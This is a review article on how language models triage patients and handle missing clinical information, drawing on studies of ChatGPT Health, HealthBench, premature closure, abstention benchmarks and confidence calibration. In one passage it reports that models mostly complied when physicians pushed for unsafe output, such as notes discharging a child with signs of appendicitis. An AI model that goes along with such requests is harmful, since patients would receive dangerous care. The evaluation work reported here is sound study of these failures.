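The first patient is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty, urinates a lot and feels slightly sick from diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Without objective data, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 answers. With the data, it did so in 11 and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other five.

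The added results should have made the emergency more obvious. Blood sugar and ketones were high, bicarbonate was low and the blood was slightly acidic, which together meet the criteria for ketoacidosis. But potassium, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and oxygen were normal. The five less urgent answers mentioned ketoacidosis or the risk of it, then gave weight to reassuring details. One reads, "Your potassium and creatinine are currently okay, which is reassuring", although normal values for these don't rule out ketoacidosis.

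A model can give a more urgent answer when vital signs and examination findings are left out, because the message then contains less evidence against an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on reassuring normal values in emergencies. That explanation fits these five answers well, but they all concern the same patient.

The second emergency, an asthma attack, doesn't show the pattern. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 15 of 16 answers without the data and 13 of 16 with them. The measurements included a slightly raised carbon dioxide level, which in an asthma attack can mean that the patient is tiring. The answers instead focused on the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and breathe without straining the neck muscles. Asthma accounted for 28 of the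 33 emergency answers that recommended too little urgency.

On 27 January, the team added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Leaving out objective data made no difference because the symptoms alone were enough to determine what these patients should do.

Data unrelated to the question can also affect an answer, though not consistently. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory values and in none of the 16 with normal ones. The researchers then tested seven such scenarios and found no consistent effect, and in one the banner appeared more often with laboratory values than without.

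### The dispute over the format

None of these figures measures whether the model pointed out missing information. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose exactly one letter, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. The prompt without objective data included a question about what "these results" might mean, although it contained no results, and a good reply would have pointed this out. ChatGPT Health could have mentioned a missing measurement in its explanation of up to 150 words, but the accuracy figures depend only on the letter.

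The model also had to state its confidence, which gave it another way to express doubt. Its average confidence was 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Once the researchers accounted for differences between the cases, confidence no longer predicted whether an answer was correct.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the format, telling Healthcare Brew that health conversations in ChatGPT do not typically unfold this way. The company told Medical Economics that it had built the feature for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, had written that performance was unlikely to be better with real patients' messages, because their test cases were complete and well organised. They also told the reviewers that they had not tried any other wording or structure for the prompt.

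In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested other formats. Their first experiment used 17 new scenarios and five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages and free answers. The difference was much larger for three of the models in the asthma scenario. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but all three recommended it in all 25 when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

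In an earlier version of the paper, based on this experiment alone, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural interaction rescues triage. They withdrew the general form of this claim after a second experiment contradicted it. The second experiment used the 60 original case descriptions (30 scenarios in two versions, without the 16 variations) and six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 and the same Claude and Gemini models. The researchers varied the wording and the answer format separately. Two language models converted free-text answers into one of the four levels.

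| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The four emergency cases are the ketoacidosis and asthma scenarios, each with and without data. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found an under-triage rate of 51.6% for these cases across the 16 variations. On the basic version that the six models received, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four.

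The free-text result of 50% looks similar to the original one, but the answers were better than that figure suggests. The judges classed all the under-triaged answers as recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without data, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check them. This is good conditional advice, but the scale had no level for "today", so the judges counted the main recommendation as "within 24 to 48 hours". When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs.

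For asthma without vital signs or examination findings, the answers typically advised going to urgent care or the emergency department within hours. A physician who checked a sample of answers thought this advice was appropriate and disagreed with the original label. That physician also co-wrote the reply, so a second opinion would be useful.

Of the 720 free-text answers to patient-style messages, 60% made the urgency depend on information the model did not have, and 9% asked the patient to take a measurement before deciding. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted these with keyword searches, so the figures are rough. Only 37% of the answers contained a direct question to the patient, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. This partly weakens OpenAI's defence, because letting these models ask questions did not ensure that they would. However, a conditional answer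 may also prompt the patient to write back with the missing fact.

The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misses emergencies, because it depends on the answer format and on two patients, mostly one of them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cannot show that the format alone caused the failures, since the models wrote new answers in each format and may have changed their advice as well as its wording. They also tested the models directly rather than through ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

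The effect of missing data has held up better. With the original prompt, the six models gave acceptable advice in 86.7% of cases with objective data and 76.9% without. In free text, the figures were 84.7% and 72.6%. But the errors differed from those of ChatGPT Health, because missing data mainly led these models to advise too little urgency. In free text, the two judges together gave 34 under-triage ratings to answers with data and 103 to answers without, while over-triage ratings rose only from 76 to 94.

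The misleading reassurance in ketoacidosis did not reappear. When the case included laboratory results, all six models sent the patient to the emergency department in every run and format. This is encouraging but doesn't refute the original finding, because ChatGPT Health had also sent the patient there in the basic version of the case. Its five failures came from other variations, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test with laboratory results.

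Nobody in this dispute tested what happens after the patient replies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is a conversation in which the patient's answers are scripted. It would also show whether a diabetic patient who is told to check their ketones, and reports a reading of 2.8, then gets the right advice.

### When vital signs arrive during a conversation

A patient's second message helps only if the model uses the information in it. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues tested this with conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The nurse first asks why the patient has come, and vital signs and medical history follow over about 20 turns.

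Srirag and colleagues generated 425 such conversations from real emergency records. They asked each model for a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5, after the first four turns and at four later points. The prompt contained the index's rules, including the one that moves an adult from level 3 to level 2 for a pulse above 100 or an oxygen level below 92%. The researchers measured agreement with the recorded level by weighted kappa, in which large errors count more than small ones and 1 is perfect agreement.

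| Model | Complete written record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

No model improved noticeably as it received the vital signs and history, and the two Qwen models got significantly worse. Turning on step-by-step reasoning did not produce steady improvement either. Deleting some of the turns after the first four hardly changed agreement, which suggests that the models were judging mostly by the opening complaint.

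The models did notice warning signs in the later turns. When asked to list them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 in the most urgent conversations and 1.8 in the least urgent. But in the four open models, whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct urgency level fell as the conversation went on. Giving these models a missing pulse reading may therefore not be enough, because they may not weigh it properly.

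To check whether the generated conversations had lost the information needed for triage, Srirag and colleagues gave 50 of them to three emergency clinicians, who could decide at each point whether to commit to a triage level or wait for more. The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models and reached agreement of 0.89 to 0.94. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.30 under the same conditions. The clinicians' high agreement shows that the conversations contained enough information for triage, although the clinicians became co-authors of the paper and such high agreement on artificial conversations may not carry over to real patients.

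The models did better on another 50 conversations, which were written by clinicians. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.42 after four turns to 0.51 at the end, and three of the six models finished above 0.55. However, no model changed significantly between the first and last points. With so few conversations, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than those tested.

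### How far can a model get without vital signs?

The most favourable evidence for triage by conversation alone comes from a study of real patients. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used 1,057 recorded conversations between nurses and patients in three South Korean emergency departments. The models received vital signs only if someone had said them aloud. They had to distinguish urgent patients (level 3 on the Korean triage scale) from less urgent ones (levels 4 and 5). The study scored their answers against the nurses' decisions, which matched the consensus of emergency physicians in 92% of a sample of 50 cases.

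Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy, 73.8%, but a program that answered "urgent" every time would have scored 72.0%, because that share of these patients were urgent. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that language models can triage accurately from conversation alone is therefore too generous.

The accuracy figure also understates Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance in one respect. The model identified 67.9% of the urgent patients and 88.9% of the less urgent ones, whereas the program that labels every patient urgent would identify none of the less urgent ones. The conversation evidently contains useful information about urgency. But missing a third of the urgent patients would be dangerous in a tool that works without a nurse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem, identifying 90.9% of the urgent patients but only 23.3% of the less urgent ones.

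Lee and colleagues then tried a longer prompt with three worked examples and instructions to infer severity from the conversation when vital signs were missing, and to avoid under-triage when still unsure. Gemini 2.5 Flash now identified 89.2% of the urgent patients but only 33.1% of the less urgent ones, and its overall accuracy stayed almost the same at 73.5%. The prompt mostly replaced under-triage with over-triage, although it improved the overall accuracy of several weaker models.

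The study left out patients at levels 1 and 2, such as those in shock or respiratory failure, because asking for consent to record could have delayed their treatment. These are the patients for whom a blood pressure or oxygen reading matters most. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a model can do without vital signs when somebody might be critically ill.

Missing vital signs were not the only cause of error among the remaining patients. Lee and colleagues set aside four cases in which the nurse had probably been wrong, which left 58 in which GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave the same wrong answer. In 25 of these, the models were too cautious, often about a minor injury after the patient had mentioned pain or bleeding. In the other 33, they were not cautious enough. A clinic or another hospital had referred 12 of those 33 patients, so another doctor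 had already thought that they needed emergency care, but nobody mentioned the reason in the conversation. Asking who had referred them, and why, might have revealed it when a blood pressure reading would not.

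## Do assistants say that the history is incomplete?

A model that must pick an urgency level gets no credit for pointing out that information is missing. Some tests do give credit for this, either by offering "inappropriate to decide" as an answer or by letting the model write freely and grading the text.

### A thousand simulated headaches

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) let models answer that the *history*, the patient's own account of the illness, was incomplete. They chose headache because doctors diagnose it almost entirely from the history. Their 1,000 simulated consultations cover 33 headache and facial pain diagnoses in equal shares, from migraine to brain tumour.

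For each case, Auger and Scott fixed the facts that the official criteria require for the diagnosis and filled in the rest at random. A simulated doctor then asked scripted questions, and a small language model, GPT-OSS 20B, wrote the patient's answers. The patients differed in how much they talked, how good their English was and how well they remembered dates. The full script covers 40 features of the illness. Each consultation contained 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it, so the shortest covered eight features.

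GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read every transcript, listed possible diagnoses and answered six questions about tests, drugs and follow-up. For the three tests (a CT scan, an MRI scan and a lumbar puncture), they could answer "Yes", "No" or "Inappropriate to decide from current information".

| Result | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
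|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inappropriate to decide" on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Emergencies sent to routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

With the full history, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time, so it had the necessary knowledge of headaches. With only 20% of the history, it still gave a definite answer to about six in seven questions about tests. Auger and Scott had expected longer lists of diagnoses when the history was short, since more conditions fit the facts, but GPT-5.2's lists stayed the same length and GPT-5-mini's became slightly shorter. With 20% of the history, the models always listed migraine when it was the true diagnosis, but they listed meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), two of the most dangerous conditions,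 in no more than half of the cases of each.

It is hard to say how high the 13.8% rate should have been, because some decisions can be made from very little information, such as whether to scan a 75-year-old with a new kind of headache. Auger and Scott did not work out how many of the decisions could not be settled from the information given. They contrast the models with doctors, who they say become more cautious when they have little information, but no doctors took the test.

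### The lumbar puncture

The decision about lumbar puncture clearly can't be made if the transcript doesn't say when the headache began. In a lumbar puncture, a doctor uses a needle to take fluid from around the spinal cord. After a bleed around the brain, the blood needs hours to break down into the pigment that the laboratory looks for, so the test is typically useful from 12 hours to 14 days after the headache began. Without the start time, nobody can tell whether the 12 hours have passed, though the doctor can find out by asking. In these cases, both models answered "Yes" or "No" instead of choosing "Inappropriate to decide".

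When the bleed had happened within the right period, GPT-5.2 advised against the puncture in 12.5% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 18.8%. When the transcript contained 40% of the history or less, the rate was 100%, even when the model had listed subarachnoid haemorrhage as a possible diagnosis.

That last figure is prominent in the paper's summary, but it comes from very few cases. Only about 30 of the 1,000 patients had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and about 12 of those had such short transcripts. The answer "No" is also ambiguous. Doctors normally scan the head first and do the puncture if the scan shows no blood. The transcripts contained the patient's answers but no scan, so "No" may have meant "not yet", and the model had no room to add an explanation.

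### Less information, less urgency

For follow-up, the models had to choose between the emergency department, a review within 48 hours, routine follow-up within six months, and self-care, with no option to decline. The rise from 7.0% to 42.9% for GPT-5.2 is for patients with conditions that can kill or blind them, about 40 at each level of completeness.

Part of this rise is unavoidable. A subarachnoid haemorrhage can look like a migraine if nobody has asked how suddenly the headache came on. Seven of the 33 diagnoses were emergencies, a much larger share than among real people with headaches, and the models were not told this. But routine follow-up is a poor default for an unexplained headache when most of the questions have not been asked, because missing an emergency is much worse than an unnecessary visit.

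Every transcript also ended with a statement that the neurological examination was normal. In the shortest transcripts, this was one of the few facts the models had. It may have led them to underestimate the risk, as the normal potassium seems to have done in the ketoacidosis case. Auger and Scott did not vary the statement, so its effect is unknown.

The simulated patients also each had a single diagnosis, and a written transcript leaves out the tone of voice and visible distress that a doctor would notice. The fixed answer choices are a bigger limitation for judging whether models flag missing information. The models could only answer "Yes", "No" or "Inappropriate to decide", so they couldn't ask when the headache started or answer "yes, if it began more than 12 hours ago". Auger and Scott nevertheless write that the models failed to request further information. The study shows that these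 two models seldom abstained when they had the option, but not whether they would have mentioned the missing information in a normal reply.

### How HealthBench grades free text

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known test of normal replies. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model has to write the next message in each. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Physicians then wrote 48,562 grading criteria, each for a particular conversation.

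Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the largest possible sum. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's medical assistant in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, which describes a user who demands the final cause of a headache but refuses to give any more information. A reply earns 5 points for expressing suitable uncertainty or answering conditionally, and another 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice. Advising the user to see a doctor therefore counts as much here as admitting that nobody can name the cause from so little information.

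Two of HealthBench's labels concern missing information and are easy to mix up. The theme *context-seeking* describes a whole conversation in which key information is missing, while *context awareness* describes single criteria, which can occur in any conversation.

Neither the context-seeking theme nor the context awareness label measures only whether a model says that information is missing. The theme covers 594 conversations, but *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) found criteria for seeking more clinical context in 1,498 English conversations, only 312 of which belong to the theme. Context awareness also includes adapting to the user's role or country, and a model can score points on it for not asking. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician's patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is rapidly getting worse, and a reply earns points for not seeking unnecessary context.

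HealthBench allows conditional answers, which the multiple-choice triage tests did not. Of 453 conversations about emergency referral on which most of the physicians agreed, 180 are "conditionally emergent", meaning that missing facts decide whether the person needs emergency care. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) explains that in these cases HealthBench accepts either a request for the missing facts or advice for each possible situation.

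Physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model normally grades replies against them, and the choice of judge can change the score a lot. *MedPsy* (2026), a study of small medical models, reports that the model Baichuan-M3-235B scored 77 with one judge and 58 with another. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which cuts HealthBench messages short, also finds that the rate of overconfident answers depends on the judge.

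### What the latest scores reveal about missing context

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was larger on HealthBench Professional, where they scored 64.7 and 60.5. These scores include a penalty for long replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench has little use left for comparing the strongest models and recommends HealthBench Professional.

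The system card has no separate score for seeking context, so the gain on HealthBench Professional could come from better flagging of missing context or from something else, such as more accurate drug doses. The professional version is also less relevant to a person at home with a stomach ache, because its 525 cases are questions from clinicians (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

Newer models do not always score higher on health conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.1%, lower than Claude Opus 5 at 62.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5. These are also overall scores.

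The table shows *MedPsy*'s results for smaller models on HealthBench Hard, the 1,000 conversations that were most difficult for earlier models. The two MedPsy models are the two Qwen3 models after further medical training.

| Model | Accuracy | Context awareness |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 57.2% | 23.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 45.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 54.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42.5% | 9.5% |
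| MedPsy 4B | 63.5% | 50.7% |
| MedPsy 1.7B | 59.8% | 48.0% |

Before the extra training, all four ordinary models scored less than half as high on context awareness as on accuracy. Training improved both, but it improved context awareness much more. The weakness in context awareness is not visible in the scores for the context-seeking theme, where Qwen3 4B Thinking reached 43%, compared with 42% on the whole hard set. This is because conversations in that theme are also graded on accuracy and completeness, which can make up for a failure to ask.

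Larger models also show this weakness. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports scores of 0.64 for accuracy and 0.23 for context awareness in a test with GPT-5. A method based on general grading criteria raised context awareness to 0.50, and a second judge gave almost the same figures. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the strongest current models may do better.

OpenAI has some evidence that assistants say when a history is incomplete. For its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians reviewed 3,500 replies to health conversations, some written by models and some by other physicians. GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users of ChatGPT had in June 2026, failed to ask for needed context less often than older models and the physicians who wrote replies. Those physicians had unlimited time and could use the internet, but not AI. OpenAI gives no figures for these failures, so the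 size of the improvement is unknown. Physicians may also ask fewer questions in a written exercise than in a clinic, where the patient can answer immediately.

### How often do models answer when physicians wanted more context?

In medicine, *premature closure* means settling on a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) measured it in five models on 861 HealthBench questions between November 2025 and April 2026. The models were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

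Overall, the rate of premature closure ranged from 20.7% for GPT-5.4 to 44.6% for DeepSeek R1. These figures include 250 questions that contained enough information to answer directly, so direct answers to them did not count as premature. Among the other 611 questions, the rates would be about 29% and 63%.

Physicians had labelled 181 questions as lacking context but showing no obvious danger. The models closed prematurely on an average of 81% of these, from 73.2% for GPT-5.4 to 96.1% for DeepSeek R1. The average was 19% for 180 questions that lacked context and might be urgent.

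Handler and colleagues compare two rates that measure different behaviour, so the comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that models react to signs of danger but do not notice missing context when a case looks harmless. On the harmless-looking questions, they counted a reply as premature if it answered directly without seeking clarification. On the urgent ones, they counted it as premature if it gave advice without suitable escalation, such as sending the person to hospital. A model that sent everyone to hospital on the urgent questions would have a rate of zero there, even if it never asked a question.

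The 81% may also include some good replies. A judge using the definition for harmless-looking questions could count a conditional answer as premature if it contained no question, although the criteria for conditionally emergent cases would accept such an answer. Instructing the models to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response" also discouraged questions. Still, most physicians would probably want to know more before advising on many of these problems, and the models usually did not ask.

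One user described recurring hand tremors without saying what brought them on. Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave some interim advice before recommending follow-up, and its reply scored 0.08. Handler and colleagues then added an instruction to express uncertainty when information is missing and to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent. With this instruction, Grok 3 mentioned possible causes briefly, put a visit to a healthcare provider first and explained when the tremor would be an emergency, and its reply scored 0.75. The second reply was safer, but it improved more by deferring to a provider and giving conditional advice than by asking about the tremor.

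With the added instruction, the overall rate fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for every model. Replies to questions with enough context hardly changed, so the models did not become more cautious about everything.

The study also includes 191 questions from HealthBench Professional in which a physician tried to provoke a bad answer. On average, the models gave in on 78% of them. This figure is weaker evidence about how models handle missing information. In one case, the user tells the model to write notes sending home a five-year-old with right-sided belly pain, fever and three positive examination signs of appendicitis. The message contained all the facts the model needed to object.

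GPT-5.4 was the main judge and also had the lowest overall rate. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same replies and agreed with it fairly well (kappa 0.69). But both judges were also among the models tested, and a check by physicians would be more convincing.

### Questions about somebody else

Parents, carers and bystanders often ask on behalf of someone who can't answer questions. A baby can't describe pain, and someone with advanced dementia may not remember falling. If a daughter finds her father unconscious, the assistant should ask how long he has been like that, whether he shook and which medicines are in the house, rather than whether his chest hurts, which she can't know. If a confused patient writes for himself, the assistant should ask whether anyone is with him.

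Neither Auger and Scott nor the HealthBench studies isolate the effect of collateral history. Some of Auger and Scott's simulated patients had unreliable memories, which is when a relative would help most, but the scripted doctor spoke only to the patient. HealthBench has conversations about other people, including clinicians' questions about their patients, but it labels conversations by the kind of reply they call for, not by who is ill.

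Flathers and colleagues solved a similar problem for mental health. They used Claude models to search the 5,000 conversations for relevant ones, and three clinicians reviewed the conversations the models selected and a sample of those they rejected. The same method could find messages from parents and carers. A direct test would then present each case with and without a witness's account and check whether the model detects that the account is missing.

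*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) comes closest to this, using real conversations from four countries in the Global South. One of its researchers examined 128 conversations with a low safety rating and found incorrect or harmful advice in 47.7% of them. That category includes advice that was unsafe for the particular patient, such as an infant, but also factual errors and missing warnings, so we can't tell from this figure how often ChatGPT failed to ask about the child.

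### General disclaimers have almost disappeared

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) measured how often models add a medical disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is not a licensed provider. In answers to medical questions, the share fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For medical images such as mammograms and chest X-rays, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

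The paper calls this decline concerning and recommends making disclaimers compulsory. Some users may have needed the reminder. But a stock disclaimer doesn't flag missing facts, so the decline is not evidence that models flag them less often than before. GPT-5.5 Instant may well ask for context more often than models did in 2022, while adding fewer disclaimers.

The paper also recommends adapting disclaimers to the severity of the case and the type of question. That is a better idea, because an adapted disclaimer could name the missing fact.

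## Do models choose to abstain in medical multiple-choice tests?

Free-text replies take a lot of work to grade, and judges often disagree about them. Many researchers therefore test abstention with exam questions, which they can grade against an answer key. The strongest models now make few mistakes on ordinary exam questions. The top score in Vals AI's *MedQA* ranking, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, was 96.5% in April 2026, and the company no longer runs new models on it. Researchers make such questions unanswerable to test whether a model can also abstain.

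Here is an invented exam question. A 26-year-old woman has pain in her lower right belly. Her pregnancy test is positive, and a scan shows a small pregnancy in the fallopian tube instead of the womb. Her pulse is 128 and her blood pressure is 78/45. What should the doctor do next?

- A. Give methotrexate, a drug that ends the pregnancy
- B. Operate at once
- C. Repeat the blood test in two days
- D. Prescribe antibiotics

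The answer is B, because the fast pulse and low blood pressure suggest that she is bleeding internally. There are three usual ways to make the question unanswerable:

- *Answer removal* deletes option B, usually with something like "None of the above" in its place.
- *Context removal* hides the description of the patient and leaves the options.
- *Altering a detail* can mean deleting the pulse and blood pressure. A and B are then both possible, since methotrexate can suit a woman who is stable. It can also mean replacing the fallopian tube with an organ that does not exist.

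After answer removal, a doctor still knows what the woman needs. If the question left out her pulse and blood pressure instead, the doctor would have to measure them before choosing. Leaving out measurements is much closer to a missing examination, but most studies use answer removal, probably because a computer program can do it without medical knowledge.

### When the right answer is not on the list

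Handler and colleagues also removed the right option from half of 500 MedQA questions. The models could leave the choice blank but weren't told which questions had been changed. When the right option was missing, they still picked a wrong one most of the time, from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.4 at 64%. Results were similar on 490 questions from African medical schools.

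When a stricter prompt told models to abstain unless they were highly confident, the average rate of wrong picks fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it also got more of the unchanged questions wrong. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

The wording of the abstention option also matters. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from difficult published cases and varied what replaced it. GPT-5.2 chose the replacement in just over half of the cases when it was worded "None of the above", in 25% when it was "I don't know" and in 20% when it was "I need assistance". Guo and colleagues treat the three labels as equivalent because each avoids a wrong answer. They suggest that models abstain less when the label gives them less authority.

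Part of the drop has a simpler explanation. If option B is missing from the question above, "None of the above" is true, but "I don't know" is false for a model that knows the woman needs surgery. This doesn't justify picking methotrexate, and it can't explain the whole drop. When the only choices were one wrong answer and "I need assistance", the 17 models in the study chose the request for assistance 36% of the time on average, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

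*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids the problem of false options. Its benchmark, MedQAbstain, removes the right answer and adds the option "I abstain", which is a decision rather than a claim about what the model knows. The prompt presents abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The researchers varied the rules for abstaining, the difficulty of the wrong options and the type of input, but leading models rarely abstained under any condition.

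### When the case is hidden

MedQAbstain also tests models with context removed. Models rarely abstained, even when the entire question was missing.

Guessing can still be a sensible way to take an exam, because the options often contain clues. Someone with medical training who saw only the four options above might guess that the patient had a pregnancy outside the womb, but even a correct guess would not justify surgery. *The illusion of readiness* (2025) tested six leading models and found that they often guessed correctly without inputs such as the questions' images.

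Removing the context is therefore a good way to test whether a model can pass a benchmark by guessing. It doesn't closely resemble a consultation, because a person who writes to a chatbot always says something about the problem.

### An organ that does not exist

MetaMedQA, an earlier test that Griot and colleagues published in 2025, adds altered and invented questions to a larger number of ordinary exam questions. Each of its 1,373 questions has four medical options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The right choice is "None of the above" for 115 questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" for 162. The questions without a correct medical option include 100 about the Glianorex, a fictional organ.

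Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, ran the test on GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. The model chose "None of the above" on 73.9% of the questions where that was the correct answer, but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 8.6% of the questions where that was correct. These two types of question make up a fifth of the test and account for about three quarters of the model's 237 errors. The model answered about 95% of the ordinary questions correctly.

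So a current model often notices that the right answer is missing, yet hardly ever says that a question can't be answered. It is less clear how much this matters for patients. *Could you be wrong* (2025) argues that picking an option in a question about the Glianorex does not prove that a model lacks self-knowledge. When its author followed up ChatGPT's answer with "could you be wrong", the model recognised that the question was hypothetical and explained that it had reasoned by analogy with real medicine. The objection is fair, although the follow-up question is also a strong hint. No doctor could examine a Glianorex, so these questions test the limits of a model's knowledge rather than its reaction to a missing observation.

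### Does stated confidence reveal the problem?

A model that has to choose an option can still express doubt by giving a low confidence figure. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) measured calibration with two numbers.

The *expected calibration error* sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence. In each bin, it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

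ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

The *rate of confident errors* is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a stated confidence above a threshold, here 80%.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 65% confidence. It gets 51 of the 60 and 34 of the 40 right, which is 85% in each group. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. Nine of the 60 confident answers are wrong, so the rate of confident errors across all 100 answers is 9%. More than half of the calibration error comes from the 40 answers where the model's confidence was too low, which is much less dangerous for a patient than confidence that is too high.

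Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings to the questions, ranging from the mildest, that some clinical details might be incomplete, to the strongest, that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Accuracy and confidence hardly changed. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% without a warning to 80% with the strongest one, and GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 90%.

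Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to take in signs of uncertainty. But the warnings were false, since the questions still contained every detail. A model that checked and found nothing missing had no reason to become less confident. The warnings also reduced GPT-4o's rate of confident errors from 18.0% to 13.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 24.8% to 16.2%.

In the second experiment, they replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table compares the results with those for the original questions without a warning.

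| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, answer removed | Confident errors, original | Confident errors, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.12 | 0.49 | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.19 | 0.49 | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 0.17 | 0.81 | 22.2% | 82.8% |
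| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 0.49 | 0.76 | 49.8% | 76.0% |

The Llama figures may be unreliable, because the paper also gives the model's total share of wrong answers as 79.8%, which is lower than its share of confident wrong answers.

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made far fewer confident errors, so it ranks very differently on the two measures. Its average confidence dropped to 69%, so it expressed some doubt through lower confidence scores instead of abstaining.

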